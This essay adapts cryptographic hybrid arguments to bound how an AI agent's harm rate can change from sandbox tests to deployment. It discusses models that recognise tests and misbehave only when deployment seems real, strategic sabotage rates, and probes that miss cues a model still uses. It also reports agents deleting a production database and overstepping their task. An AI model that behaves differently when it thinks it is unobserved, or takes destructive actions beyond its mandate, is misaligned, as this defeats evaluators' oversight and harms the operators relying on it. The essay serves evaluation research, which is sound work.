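# Hybrid arguments and chains of intermediate distributions in AI safety evaluation

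## What an evaluation has to show about deployment

A hybrid argument is a proof method from cryptography. It shows that two probability distributions are hard to tell apart by placing a sequence of others between them, showing that each is hard to tell from the next, and adding up the small differences. The same method could be used in AI safety, where the two distributions would be the situations in which developers test a model and those it meets in real use. Before release, developers can observe the model only in tests. If the tests are hard enough to tell from real use, the model's behaviour cannot differ much between them, because it has little to base a difference on.

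Suppose a developer has tested a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself, on 10,000 tasks in a sandbox, a programming environment sealed off from outside systems. The agent took a harmful action, such as deleting data without being asked, in 10 of those tasks, a rate of 0.1%. A company is about to give the agent access to real repositories, with live credentials and a production database. The company needs to estimate the rate of harmful actions in this new setting.

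Part of the uncertainty is sampling error. Ten events in 10,000 independent trials are consistent with a true sandbox rate of about 0.05% to 0.18% at 95% confidence, and more tests would narrow that range. But more sandbox tests would not reduce the uncertainty about whether the rate carries over to the repositories. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows why with a short construction. Suppose a model does harm in exactly one kind of situation, which hardly ever comes up in the tests but comes up nearly all the time in use. The model can have a clean test record and still do harm almost every time someone uses it. The sandbox rate therefore gives no upper bound on the deployment rate without an assumption that links the two settings.

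Developers need such a link whenever they argue for a release. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe a safety case as a structured rationale that the probability of a catastrophe, in a stated setting and over a stated period, is below a threshold such as 0.1%. That threshold covers the whole deployment, so it is much stricter than allowing one harmful action per thousand tasks. They name two weak points in arguments that rest on a model's good behaviour in tests: the deployment environment may differ from the tested one, and rare inputs may never come up in testing.

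### Harm rates and judges

The evaluation distribution (D_0) is the probability distribution from which a test's situations are drawn. The deployment distribution (D_k) is the distribution of situations the model encounters in real use. If 30% of the sandbox tasks involve a database and 60% of the company's tasks do, D_0 and D_k differ by at least 30 percentage points. For an agent, a situation has to include both the opening instructions and the environment's responses to its commands, since both can carry clues about whether the agent is in a test or in deployment.

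A judge, J, is the rule that marks a model's output in a situation as harmful (1) or not (0). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a grading scheme that could easily be turned into one. A model scored coding sessions from 0 to 10, where 0 meant a fully reversible action in the local workspace, 7 meant production-level damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. A judge could count scores of 7 or more as harmful. Lowering that threshold to 3 may well raise the harm rate for the same sessions, even though the model being evaluated hasn't changed. Kaur makes the general point that a harm rate depends on the scoring rule and the sampling procedure as well as on the model.

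Deleting a table in a throwaway sandbox container is fully reversible, so a judge J that scores actual consequences would give it a 0, but it would give the same command a 7 in the company's repository. The scores are comparable only if J applies the same standard in both places, such as whether the command would destroy data on a live system.

With M for the model, the harm rate h(D) is the probability that the judge marks the model's output harmful when situations come from D:

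h(D) = Pr[J(x, M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

The developer has estimated h(D_0) at 0.001. The company needs h(D_k).

### Telling two distributions apart

A distinguisher is any procedure that takes a sample from one of two distributions and outputs 1 or 0 as a guess about which one it came from. Its advantage, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the absolute difference between its probabilities of outputting 1 on the two distributions. Suppose coin A lands heads 50% of the time and coin B 60%, and the distinguisher is given a single toss of one coin. The rule "output 1 on heads" outputs 1 with probability 0.5 for coin A and 0.6 for coin B, so its advantage is 0.1. A rule that always outputs 1 has an advantage of 0 because its output is the same for both coins.

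Total variation distance is the largest advantage any distinguisher could have, with no limit on computation. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each outcome (Karpman 2023, *A short introduction to provable security in symmetric cryptography*). For the coins this is ½(|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4|) = 0.1, so no rule has a larger advantage than the simple one. Experimenters often report a related number, the AUROC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random sample of one class above a random sample of the other, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a single toss of these coins gives 0.55.

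The distance between A and B depends heavily on the sample size, and after 100 tosses of the same coin it is nearly 0.7. A coding session is more like 100 tosses than one, because it contains many file names, timestamps and command outputs, each of which may be a weak clue by itself.

Total variation distance allows for a distinguisher with unlimited computing power, which no real distinguisher has. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no distinguisher within a stated computing limit has more than a tiny advantage. Distributions that are very far apart in total variation distance can still be computationally indistinguishable. For example, a program that stretches a random 128-bit key into 256 random-looking bits can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings. A distinguisher that tried every key would almost never err, so the total variation distance from true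 randomness is almost 1. A distinguisher that can try only 2^40 keys, about a trillion, finds the right one with probability 2^−88. If the program is a good one, no other distinguisher with a similar computing limit does appreciably better.

Cryptographers usually let the advantage shrink as some parameter, such as the key length, grows. Wichs and Kiffer (2017), in *Computationally secure cryptography*, choose this version because fixed limits on time and advantage are cumbersome and the right values are unclear. A safety evaluation concerns one model and one deployment, with no key length to increase, so it needs fixed limits. The course slides *Computational Indistinguishability* (2008) define two distributions as (t, ε)-indistinguishable if no procedure that runs in time t has an advantage above ε.

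All this applies to the coding agent because the agent followed by the judge is itself a distinguisher: a situation goes in, and a 1 or a 0 comes out. If the harm rate were 0.1% in the sandbox and 2.1% in the repositories, then running the agent and reading off the judge's mark would separate the settings with an advantage of 0.02. This is a small example of a reduction, a proof that turns success at one task into success at another at a stated cost, here one run of the agent and one of the judge. Read the other way, it gives a bound:

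|h(D_0) − h(D_k)| ≤ the total variation distance between D_0 and D_k.

The best advantage within a computing budget can replace the total variation distance, provided that the budget covers running the agent and the judge.

### Two reasons for a gap in behaviour

An honest model can have different harm rates in the two settings because the inputs differ. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes data in one database task out of 300 and does no harm elsewhere. If 30% of sandbox tasks and 60% of the company's tasks involve databases, its harm rate is 0.1% in the sandbox and 0.2% at the company, even though its error rate on database tasks is the same in both.

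A sandbox can also hide the mistake. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that in April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, with a single call to its cloud provider. When the company's engineers confronted the agent, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the area for trying out changes, according to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026). An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the guess is plausible, and in a sandbox it would have done no harm. Anthropic keeps an internal log of similar incidents, including the upload of an engineer's access token to a compute cluster, and attributes those it describes to an overeager model taking initiative the user had not intended.

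Test inputs and real inputs differ measurably. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However, those queries were ordinary chat, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the test prompts differ from real attacks.

The other reason for a gap is that the model recognises the test and acts on it. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are separate. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to act on this recognition in a harmless way, by writing Python type hints (optional notes on what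 kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in evaluations than in deployment. That behaviour was trained in deliberately, but OpenAI states that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. The influence need not make a model look safer. In a robot-control test in *SayDo* (2026), a model reasoned that the environment was a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, then guessed that it was meant to pour the liquid, and poured it.

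*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through how this could affect a case much like the coding agent's. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, releases it only if the company never catches it writing insecure code, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company assumes a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code once deployed.

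- If a misaligned assistant sabotaged 1% of tasks everywhere, it would pass with probability 0.99^1,000, and a clean record would bring the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000.
- If it can always tell tests from real use, it behaves well in every test, and the clean record is worthless as evidence.
- If it cannot tell them apart at all, it has to pick one rate of sabotage for both. On the simplest assumptions about its payoffs, the best choice is about 1 in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing and then about 10 vulnerabilities in use.

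In the last case, tests and deployment are perfectly indistinguishable and the harm rate is 0.1% in both, yet ten vulnerabilities still get through. Even a flawless hybrid argument can show only that the harm rate in testing also holds in deployment. The company has to decide separately whether that rate is acceptable.

Partial recognition can be almost as bad as full recognition. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness*, an online essay from 2026, points out that a misaligned model doesn't need to recognize tests if it behaves well by default and deviates only when something convinces it that the situation is real. Suppose 1% of the company's tasks contain such a sign, the sandbox never does, and the agent causes harm whenever it sees one. The agent passes with a harm rate of 0.1% in the sandbox, but its rate in the repositories is about 1.1%, eleven times as high, even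 though the sign distinguishes the two settings with an advantage of only 0.01. Extra sandbox tests would not help, because the sign never appears in them.

A trigger is an input feature that makes a model switch to different behaviour, whether the switch is strategic or an accident of training. If a trigger appears in one out of 100,000 sandbox tasks, there is about a 90% chance that none of 10,000 tests will contain it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that evaluators who see only inputs and outputs cannot reliably estimate the deployment risk of such models as long as the expected number of times the trigger appears in testing stays bounded.

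The inequality above covers both honest error and recognition, since it refers only to the input situations and the resulting marks. This is useful because the line between the two is not always clear. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that analyses of the model's internals indicate it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. This behaviour is hardly an honest mistake, but it need not involve recognising a test.

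The bound covers every possible behavior, so it has to allow for the worst case. In the database example, the two distributions differ by at least 0.3, so the inequality permits a gap of 30 percentage points or more, while the honest agent's harm rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points. If honest error is the only concern, it is better to measure the error rate on each type of task and reweight those rates to match deployment. The bound is useful when a model might use every difference it can find between the two distributions.

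### The idea of a chain

The sandbox, D_0, and the company's repositories, D_k, differ in so many ways at once that they are hard to compare directly, so the evaluator places intermediate distributions between them, which cryptographers call hybrids. These might be the sandbox with a copy of the company's code in it, then recorded sessions from real engineers with simulated command outputs. The whole sequence is a chain, each adjacent pair is a link, and ε_i is the advantage on link i. The harm rates at the two ends differ by at most ε_1 + … + ε_k. If the harm rate in the sandbox is 0.1%, four links of 0.0005 each imply a rate of at most 0.3% in the repositories. Four links of 0.01 each raise that bound to 4.1%, which would probably not satisfy the company. A chain's usefulness therefore depends on how the errors add, how the intermediates are chosen, and when the chain breaks. If some distinguisher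 within the budget separates the sandbox from the repositories with an advantage of 0.3, the link advantages must sum to at least 0.3, however many links there are. The safe-to-dangerous shift also remains however realistic the test is, because a test must prevent real harm and a useful deployment cannot fully do so, as *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues.

Nobody appears to have published a complete chain for a real safety evaluation, though some of the parts exist. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has the closest thing to an intermediate distribution. In its simulated deployments, three measures of evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were within a factor of 2.6 of their production rates, much closer than in traditional tests. However, a bound on ε_i has to hold for every distinguisher within the budget, not just these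 three measures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model remarks that it is in a test during evaluations and in deployment traffic, and cautions that a model's silence is no evidence that it is unaware. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* comes closer to a bound. It proposes having human experts, with help from AI, try to tell stand-in tests from stand-in deployments, and treating their failure as evidence that a model of similar ability would fail too. The experiment is still a proposal, and the main gap the paper acknowledges is that a model might be better than people at choosing where to look for clues.

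## How the hybrid argument works in cryptography

The method comes from proofs about encryption in the early 1980s. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) wanted to let people play cards over the telephone. This requires encryption that hides every detail of a message, since a player who learned just the colour of a hidden card could spoil the game. Their scheme encrypts each bit separately. The receiver publishes a large number N, the product of two secret primes. The sender encodes a 0 as a random square modulo N (the remainder when some square number is divided by N) and a 1 as a random non-square of a type that no quick test rules out. Modulo 21, for example, 4 is a square and 5 is not. Anyone who knows the primes can easily tell squares from non-squares, and Goldwasser and Micali assumed that nobody can do so efficiently without them.

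Goldwasser and Micali's security proof in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984) already contains a chain. Suppose an eavesdropper can tell encryptions of two n-bit messages, u and v, apart with advantage ε. If u is changed into v one bit at a time, the eavesdropper's probability of answering 1 must jump by at least ε/n between some two messages that differ in a single bit. Goldwasser and Micali describe this as a "sampling walk" along the edges of a hypercube whose corners are the possible messages. They then put a number q, which may or may not be a square, in the position of that bit, and the eavesdropper's answers reveal which it is. Because the jump may be small, they repeat the test many times, each time multiplying q by a fresh random square, which never changes whether it is a square. An eavesdropper who could break the encryption could therefore also solve the number-theory problem of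 telling squares from non-squares.

Yao's *Theory and application of trapdoor functions* (1982) based a framework for pseudorandom number generation on the information that a feasible computation can extract. Pseudorandomness soon became a standard application of chains of intermediate distributions. Shoup's *Sequences of Games* (2004) cites a 1986 paper by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali on pseudorandom functions as a clear early example, though not the earliest.

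### The lemma and its proof

Take a chain of distributions D_0, D_1, …, D_k and any one distinguisher, A. Let p_i be the probability that A outputs 1 on a sample from D_i, so that A's advantage on the two ends is |p_0 − p_k|. The difference between the ends is the sum of the differences along the way:

p_0 − p_k = (p_0 − p_1) + (p_1 − p_2) + … + (p_{k−1} − p_k).

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Every intermediate p_i appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and so cancels. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

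|p_0 − p_k| ≤ |p_0 − p_1| + |p_1 − p_2| + … + |p_{k−1} − p_k|.

If A has advantage ε on the ends, the k terms on the right add up to at least ε, so their average is at least ε/k. The largest term is at least the average, so A has an advantage of at least ε/k on some link.

Suppose that k = 4 and A outputs 1 with probabilities 0.50, 0.53, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.60 along the chain. Its advantage between the two ends is 0.10. Its advantages on the links are 0.03, 0.01, 0.06 and 0.02, which add up to 0.12 rather than 0.10 because the probability falls on the second link and rises on the others. By the lemma, at least one link must have an advantage of at least 0.025, and here the first and third do.

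By the lemma, if no distinguisher within the computing budget has an advantage above ε_i on link i, none has an advantage above ε_1 + … + ε_k on the ends. *Lecture notes on Indistinguishability* (Reyzin, 2019) shows that when the links have different budgets, the smallest one applies to the whole chain. For example, if one link is secure only against a second of computation, so is the chain, even if every other link would withstand a year.

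The lemma holds for any sequence of distributions, so the hard part is finding intermediates for which we can bound the difference between each neighboring pair. Malkin and Kang (2014), in *Hybrid Arguments*, give an example in which a failed proof supplies the intermediate. Let G be a pseudorandom generator, such as the key-stretching program in the previous section, and let s be its short random input. The goal is to prove that running G twice, giving G(G(s)), still produces output that looks random. A natural first attempt takes a string x that is either G(s) or truly random, applies G to it, and gives the result to a distinguisher that is assumed to tell G(G(s)) from true randomness. This works when x is G(s). But when x is a truly random string r, the distinguisher receives G(r), which is neither G(G(s)) nor truly random.

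The proof that G(G(s)) is hard to tell from a truly random string uses G(r) as an intermediate, where G is a pseudorandom generator, s is a random seed, and r is a truly random string as long as G(s). G(G(s)) is hard to tell from G(r) because anyone who could tell them apart could also tell G(s) from r by applying G first. G(r) is hard to tell from a truly random string because G is a pseudorandom generator. If the advantage in distinguishing each of these pairs is at most ε, the advantage in distinguishing G(G(s)) from a truly random string is at most 2ε.

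### Replacing k blocks one at a time

The standard example has more links. Let G be the program from the previous section that stretches a random 128-bit key into a 256-bit block. Suppose someone runs G on k independent keys and publishes the k blocks in a row. A single block is hard to tell from 256 truly random bits, but the row gives a distinguisher k places to look for a flaw. The question is whether the row is still hard to tell from k truly random blocks.

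Let D_i be the distribution in which the first i blocks are truly random and the rest come from G. With four blocks and the same probabilities as before, the chain looks like this:

| Distribution | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Probability that A outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D_0 | from G | from G | from G | from G | 0.50 |
| D_1 | random | from G | from G | from G | 0.53 |
| D_2 | random | random | from G | from G | 0.52 |
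| D_3 | random | random | random | from G | 0.58 |
| D_4 | random | random | random | random | 0.60 |

Neighbouring rows differ in one block. If A can tell the top row from the bottom row, it can also tell some pair of neighbours apart, and the only thing that distinguishes those neighbours is whether one block came from G. The remaining job is to turn A into a distinguisher for single blocks. The lecture slides *Defining security of cryptographic primitives* do this with a reduction, here called B. It receives one 256-bit block z, the challenge, which is either an output of G or truly random, and proceeds as follows:

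1. Choose a position j at random from 1 to k.
2. Fill the positions before j with truly random blocks.
3. Put z in position j.
4. Fill the positions after j with outputs of G on fresh random keys.
5. Run A on the row and output whatever A outputs.

If z came from G, the row is a sample from D_{j−1}. If z is truly random, the row is a sample from D_j. Since j is equally likely to be any position, B outputs 1 with probability (p_0 + … + p_{k−1})/k in the first case and (p_1 + … + p_k)/k in the second. Subtracting one from the other cancels every term except p_0 and p_k, so B's advantage is exactly |p_0 − p_k|/k, or ε/k. With the numbers in the table, B outputs 1 with probability 0.5325 on a block from G and 0.5575 on a random block. The difference is 0.025, a quarter of A's advantage.

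B would do better by always using position 3, where A's advantage is 0.06, but the lemma proves that a good position exists without identifying it. Goldwasser and Micali found theirs by sampling to estimate how often the eavesdropper answers 1 at each step of the walk. Choosing a position at random is simpler. It also gives one reduction that works for all key lengths, even though cryptographers let the number of blocks grow with the key length and the best position may be different for each length.

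B takes longer than A because it has to generate up to k − 1 blocks as well as run A. Reyzin subtracts this extra time from the budget. If no distinguisher running in time t has an advantage above δ on one block, and B's extra work takes time s, then no distinguisher running in time t − s has an advantage above kδ on the row. Suppose that a budget of 2^40 key trials gives an advantage of at most 2^−88 on one block, as with the good generator in the previous section. On a row of 2^20 blocks, about a million, the bound is 2^−68, and generating the other blocks uses only about a millionth of the budget. The factor k hardly matters when the advantage is this small, but it can matter a great deal elsewhere, and Fefferman, Shaltiel and colleagues (2010) look for ways to avoid it in *On beating the hybrid argument*.

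### Steps between games

In many proofs the adversary may choose messages, see how they are encrypted and choose again, rather than only look at a sample. Cryptographers describe this as a game between the adversary and a challenger, who follows fixed rules. Game 0 is the real attack. The proof changes the rules a little at a time until it reaches a game in which the adversary's chance of winning is obvious, often exactly 1/2. If S_i is the event that the adversary wins Game i, the proof has to bound |Pr[S_i] − Pr[S_{i+1}]| at every step. Shoup finds that three kinds of step seem to be enough. One relies on indistinguishability, one relies on a failure event being rare, and one only restates the game in an equivalent form.

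**Indistinguishability.** Shoup's example is ElGamal encryption, which works in a group (a set of elements that can be multiplied together) where every element is a power of one element γ. The receiver keeps a random number x secret and publishes γ^x. To send a message m, the sender picks a random y and sends γ^y together with γ^(xy)·m. In Game 0, the adversary names two messages, the challenger encrypts one of them at random, and the adversary guesses which one was encrypted. Game 1 is the same except that the challenger multiplies the message by γ^z, for a random z, instead of by γ^(xy). This random multiplier hides the message completely, so the adversary guesses correctly in Game 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

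The change from γ^(xy) to γ^z is safe under the Decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that no efficient procedure can tell triples (γ^x, γ^y, γ^(xy)) from triples (γ^x, γ^y, γ^z) with more than a negligible advantage. As in the block example, the reduction builds its own challenge, here a triple of unknown type, into the adversary's game. It plays the challenger with that triple and outputs 1 if the adversary guesses correctly. The adversary is playing Game 0 if the triple has the form (γ^x, γ^y, γ^(xy)) and Game 1 if it has the other form. The adversary's edge over 1/2 in the real attack therefore equals the reduction's advantage on the triples.

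**A rare failure event.** Sometimes two games run identically unless something unlikely happens. The bound then comes from what Shoup calls the Difference Lemma. Let S, T and F be events in the same probability space, and suppose that S and T coincide whenever F does not occur. Then

|Pr[S] − Pr[T]| ≤ Pr[F].

To prove it, split each probability according to whether F occurs:

Pr[S] = Pr[S and F] + Pr[S and not F],

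Pr[T] = Pr[T and F] + Pr[T and not F].

The last terms on the two lines are equal by assumption, so they cancel when we subtract, leaving |Pr[S and F] − Pr[T and F]|. Both probabilities lie between 0 and Pr[F], so they differ by at most Pr[F].

Suppose a challenger hands out 2^20 random 128-bit labels. In one game it draws them independently, and in the other it redraws any label that has already come up. The games are identical unless a label repeats. There are fewer than 2^39 pairs of labels, and each pair matches with probability 2^−128, so the chance of a repeat is below 2^−89. An adversary's advantage in telling the games apart is therefore also below 2^−89, however much computing power it has. Bounding the probability of other failure events requires an assumption. If F is the event that the adversary forges a signature, for example, Pr[F] is small only if forging signatures is hard,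 and bounding it may take a separate sequence of games.

The lemma allows anything to happen once F occurs. If sandbox and company tasks are otherwise alike, F can be the appearance of a sign of real deployment, which occurs in 1% of the company's tasks. The harm rate can then rise by at most one percentage point from the sandbox to the company's tasks. It rose by almost that much, so the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the agent.

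Both events must be defined on the same probability space, which in practice means running the two games on the same random choices. Shoup also gives a version for separate spaces. It requires two probabilities to be the same in both games: that a failure occurs, and that the adversary wins and no failure occurs.

The third type of step, **pure rewriting**, describes the same game in a different way, so Pr[S_i] = Pr[S_{i+1}] and the step adds nothing to the adversary's advantage. It puts the game in a form to which one of the other steps applies. Rosulek (2019), in *The Basics of Provable Security*, lists plainly harmless changes, such as altering a variable that the program never uses, unrolling a loop, or copying a subroutine into the place that calls it. Such changes are common in real proofs. Reyzin describes a proof that encryption with a pseudorandom pad is secure, in which seven steps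 connect the first game to the last. Five of them are rewriting steps, and the other two each replace a pseudorandom string with a random one or the reverse, so the total advantage is at most 2ε rather than 7ε.

Shoup would reserve the term "hybrid argument" for sequences of indistinguishability steps, and thinks it is a stretch to use it for proofs with failure events. The errors add in the same way in both kinds of proof.

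### Conditions for the argument to work

The lemma requires no assumptions, but a security proof also depends on five further conditions that usually hold in cryptography. A safety evaluation that uses the method would have to meet these conditions or replace them.

- Each link rests on a stated hardness assumption. Goldwasser and Micali could say that telling squares from non-squares modulo N was one of the main algorithmic problems Gauss discussed in 1801, and that nobody had solved it efficiently since. The assumption covers every efficient procedure, including ones that nobody has yet invented. No comparable problem stands between a coding agent and the knowledge that it is in a sandbox, so an evaluator needs some other reason to believe that every distinguisher within the budget will fail.
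- The advantage on each link is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in the key length. If it's too large for comfort, the designer can use a longer key. An evaluator can't do that, and has to compare the advantages with the harm rate that matters.
- The number of links is at most polynomial in the key length. A polynomial times a negligible quantity is still negligible, which is the last step of Malkin and Kang's general recipe. With 2^n links of advantage 2^−n each, the bound would be 1 and would exclude nothing. If the company can tolerate a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the harm rate, 20 links leave an average allowance of 0.0001 per link. Adding intermediates helps only if the advantages on the links fall faster than their number rises.
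- The designer chooses every intermediate. Nobody needs to send a row of blocks that is half random and half pseudorandom, since it exists only for the proof. An evaluator can invent artificial intermediates too. But the cryptographer also has an exact mathematical description of both ends, whereas the company's engineers and systems determine D_k, and the evaluator knows it only from observation.
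- Anyone can sample from every distribution in the chain. G is public and random keys are easy to generate, so B could fill the other k − 1 positions by itself.

The lemma doesn't require sampling, but the reduction does. *Defining security of cryptographic primitives* explicitly requires, in the theorem about many samples, efficient algorithms that sample from both of the distributions being compared. Without them the theorem can fail. Suppose a source emits one of two fixed 256-bit strings with equal probability, and no distinguisher within the budget has either string stored or can compute it. One output may then be indistinguishable from a truly random string. But two outputs match half the time, and two truly random strings almost never do, so checking for a match gives an advantage of about 1/2. B can't use this test on a single output because it can't produce the second one.

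Goldreich and Sudan (1998) note in *Computational Indistinguishability: A Sample Hierarchy* that such a jump cannot happen when both distributions are efficiently computable. It also cannot happen if distinguishers may carry suitable stored data, because one of them could then store the two strings and recognise a single output. An evaluator has no program that generates next month's repositories and users, so a bound on how well anything can classify one coding session need not extend to an agent that remembers many. Recorded sessions could serve as stored data in place of the missing program, as long as the deployment still resembles the one in which the company recorded them.

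## The evaluated model as the distinguisher

In a cryptographic proof the distinguisher is hypothetical. A safety evaluation already contains a real one, the coding agent followed by the judge. For link i of a chain, which joins D_{i−1} to D_i, the reduction takes a sample x from one of the two distributions and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model M on x.
2. Pass x and the model's output to the judge J.
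3. Output J's mark, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

Call this procedure the composite. No part of it tries to guess where x came from, since M works on its task and J looks for harm, but it has an advantage all the same. By the definition of the harm rate, the composite outputs 1 with probability h(D_{i−1}) on samples from D_{i−1} and with probability h(D_i) on samples from D_i. Its advantage on the link is therefore exactly |h(D_{i−1}) − h(D_i)|. If no distinguisher within a budget that covers M and J has an advantage above ε_i, the harm rate changes by at most ε_i across the link. Adding up the links gives

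|h(D_0) − h(D_k)| ≤ ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_k.

Suppose the coding agent has a harm rate of 0.1% in the sandbox, and the evaluator places four intermediate distributions between the sandbox and the company's repositories, making five links. If each link has an advantage of at most 0.002, the harm rate in the repositories is at most 0.001 + 5 × 0.002 = 0.011, or 1.1%. On 10,000 company tasks, this bound allows an average of 110 harmful actions, compared with 10 at the sandbox rate. The links account for almost all of the bound. Even if the true sandbox rate were 0.18%, the top of its 95% range, the bound would rise only to about 1.2%, so the developer would gain more from making neighboring distributions closer than from running more sandbox tests.

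The inequality also works in reverse. If the company later measures a harm rate of 3%, the composite has an advantage of 0.029 between the two ends and at least 0.0058 on some link, nearly three times what the evaluator claimed. A harmful deployment would show only that the evaluator was wrong about a sandbox. That is much less surprising than a successful attack on Goldwasser and Micali's encryption, which would solve a famous problem in number theory.

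*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines the security of AI systems through cryptographic games in which an outsider may inject training data or prompts. It uses a yes-or-no predicate, much like J, to mark whether a result is helpful and harmless. In the composite, the model under evaluation takes the place of the outside adversary, whether or not it intends harm.

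Since x includes the environment's responses to the agent's commands, "run M on x" means letting the agent act until it stops. The agent may compare the system clock with the dates on files, or look up whether a colleague named in the code exists. A distinguisher that chooses its own commands might therefore tell the sandbox from the repository even if recorded sessions from the two look alike.

### A distinguisher as capable as the model

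The bound requires only that the composite distinguisher's advantage be small. But the evaluator cannot measure that advantage on the last link without running M in deployment, so they must make a claim about a class of distinguishers that includes the composite. The compute limit for this class must be at least what M and J use together.

Suppose the agent has 100 billion active parameters and reads 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) in a session. At two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, reading the session takes about 2 × 10^16 operations. A classifier with 100 million parameters needs a thousandth of that to read the same session. If the classifier fails to tell the sandbox from the repositories, its failure is evidence only about distinguishers with a thousandth of the agent's compute.

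A model's ability to distinguish tests from deployment depends on its weights as well as its running time, because the weights store what it learned in training, possibly including how companies build sandboxes. Anthropic faced this difficulty in its hypothetical sketches of safety cases for more capable models, published in 2024. One sketch assumes a procedure for generating simulated situations that the model cannot distinguish from real high-stakes deployment. This amounts to a chain with a single link. To check the assumption, the imagined developers collect simulated examples and, with users' permission, real deployment examples. They then train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and measure how often it labels deployment examples as deployment and how often it mislabels simulations as deployment. The difference between those two rates is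 the probe's advantage. With rates of 52% and 50%, for example, the advantage is 0.02.

Anthropic doubts that this check would be conclusive. A trained probe can overestimate the model's ability to distinguish the two datasets, because it can exploit any systematic difference between them, including accidental ones that the model could never use. Asking the model to classify situations without any examples errs toward underestimating this ability. Underestimates are worse for a chain, because underestimating ε_i can make the bound false, whereas overestimating it only makes the bound loose. Showing the model a few examples would be a compromise, but Anthropic finds any particular setup hard to justify, because nobody knows what information the model already has. For example, it might have learned the telltale features from a blog post in its training data.

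A probe can also miss a difference that the model uses. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, fine-tuned open-weight models so that a probe, a small neural network reading their last layer, could no longer recover a given cue. In one experiment, the cue was whether the prompt set up a scientist or a flat-earther, and the unwanted behaviour was agreeing with a false claim in the flat-earther's case. The probe's accuracy fell to about chance at a training pressure of roughly 0.5, but one of the models went on agreeing with the false claim until the pressure reached about 1.0. Between those pressures, the probe's measured advantage would have been near zero while the model's behaviour still depended on the cue. A failed probe is therefore weak support for a small ε_i, although the experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because it used a single test prompt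 and personas instead of tests and deployments.

*Bounding eval awareness of human level AI* suggests training a classifier on top of the evaluated model itself, using labelled transcripts collected by human red-teamers. This comes closer to what the reduction requires, since the classifier has the model's computing budget and stored knowledge. The proposal depends on the judgement that a model of roughly human-expert level could not undermine such training. The paper also recommends testing the classifier on kinds of evaluation missing from its training data, because otherwise it may only learn to recognise the kinds the developers built. Even with this test, the classifier is limited to the evidence that people chose to gather.

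The judge's resources matter too. If J is a grading model about as large as M, the computing budget roughly doubles. If J is a security expert who spends two days on each code change, the hardness claim has to cover whatever that expert can notice, which is hard to infer from limits on computing time. Villa and colleagues assume that their predicate exists, but they also hold that nobody can define correctness or usefulness algorithmically for systems with so many purposes. An evaluator could avoid accounting for the judge's resources by bounding the total variation distance, which covers every judge. The sandbox and the repositories would then have to be nearly identical in distribution, not merely hard to tell apart.

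### One judge and one model along the whole chain

The sum telescopes because each intermediate harm rate appears twice, with opposite signs. If the evaluator changes the judge or the model partway through the chain, the two values differ and no longer cancel.

Suppose the sandbox uses an automatic grader, J_0, while the company cares about its own engineers' verdicts, J_k. The Difference Lemma from the previous section covers this change, with "the judges disagree" as the failure event. The gap between the two reported harm rates is then at most

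ε_1 + … + ε_k + Pr[J_0 and J_k disagree on a session from D_k].

If the automatic grader and the engineers would disagree on 0.5% of the company's sessions, the bound rises from 1.1% to 1.6%. Agreement that close would be hard to achieve, and the remaining disagreement still adds more to the bound than two of the five links do. Villa and colleagues expect such disagreements because users, developers and regulators may each want a different predicate.

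A judge can also have information that the sample does not contain. Suppose the agent cannot tell a copy of the database from the live one, but J uses the company's asset register to identify them. Even if the agent deletes tables equally often in both settings, its harm rate will jump from zero in the sandbox to above zero in the repositories. Assuming that the situations are hard to distinguish does not bound this jump, because J no longer depends only on x and M(x). To keep the bound, J has to score a command by what the command would do if the situation were what it appears to be.

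The model must also stay the same, which for an agent includes much more than its weights. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) list other components that can change after an evaluation, such as the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the descriptions of the agent's tools, the documents it searches and the code that edits its output. In a test on 120 tasks with a small open-weight model, they raised the sampling temperature (how random the choice of each token is) from 0 to 0.7, and a third of the outputs changed. Rewording the system prompt changed none, so a small edit is not necessarily a problem, but it's hard to predict which edits will be.

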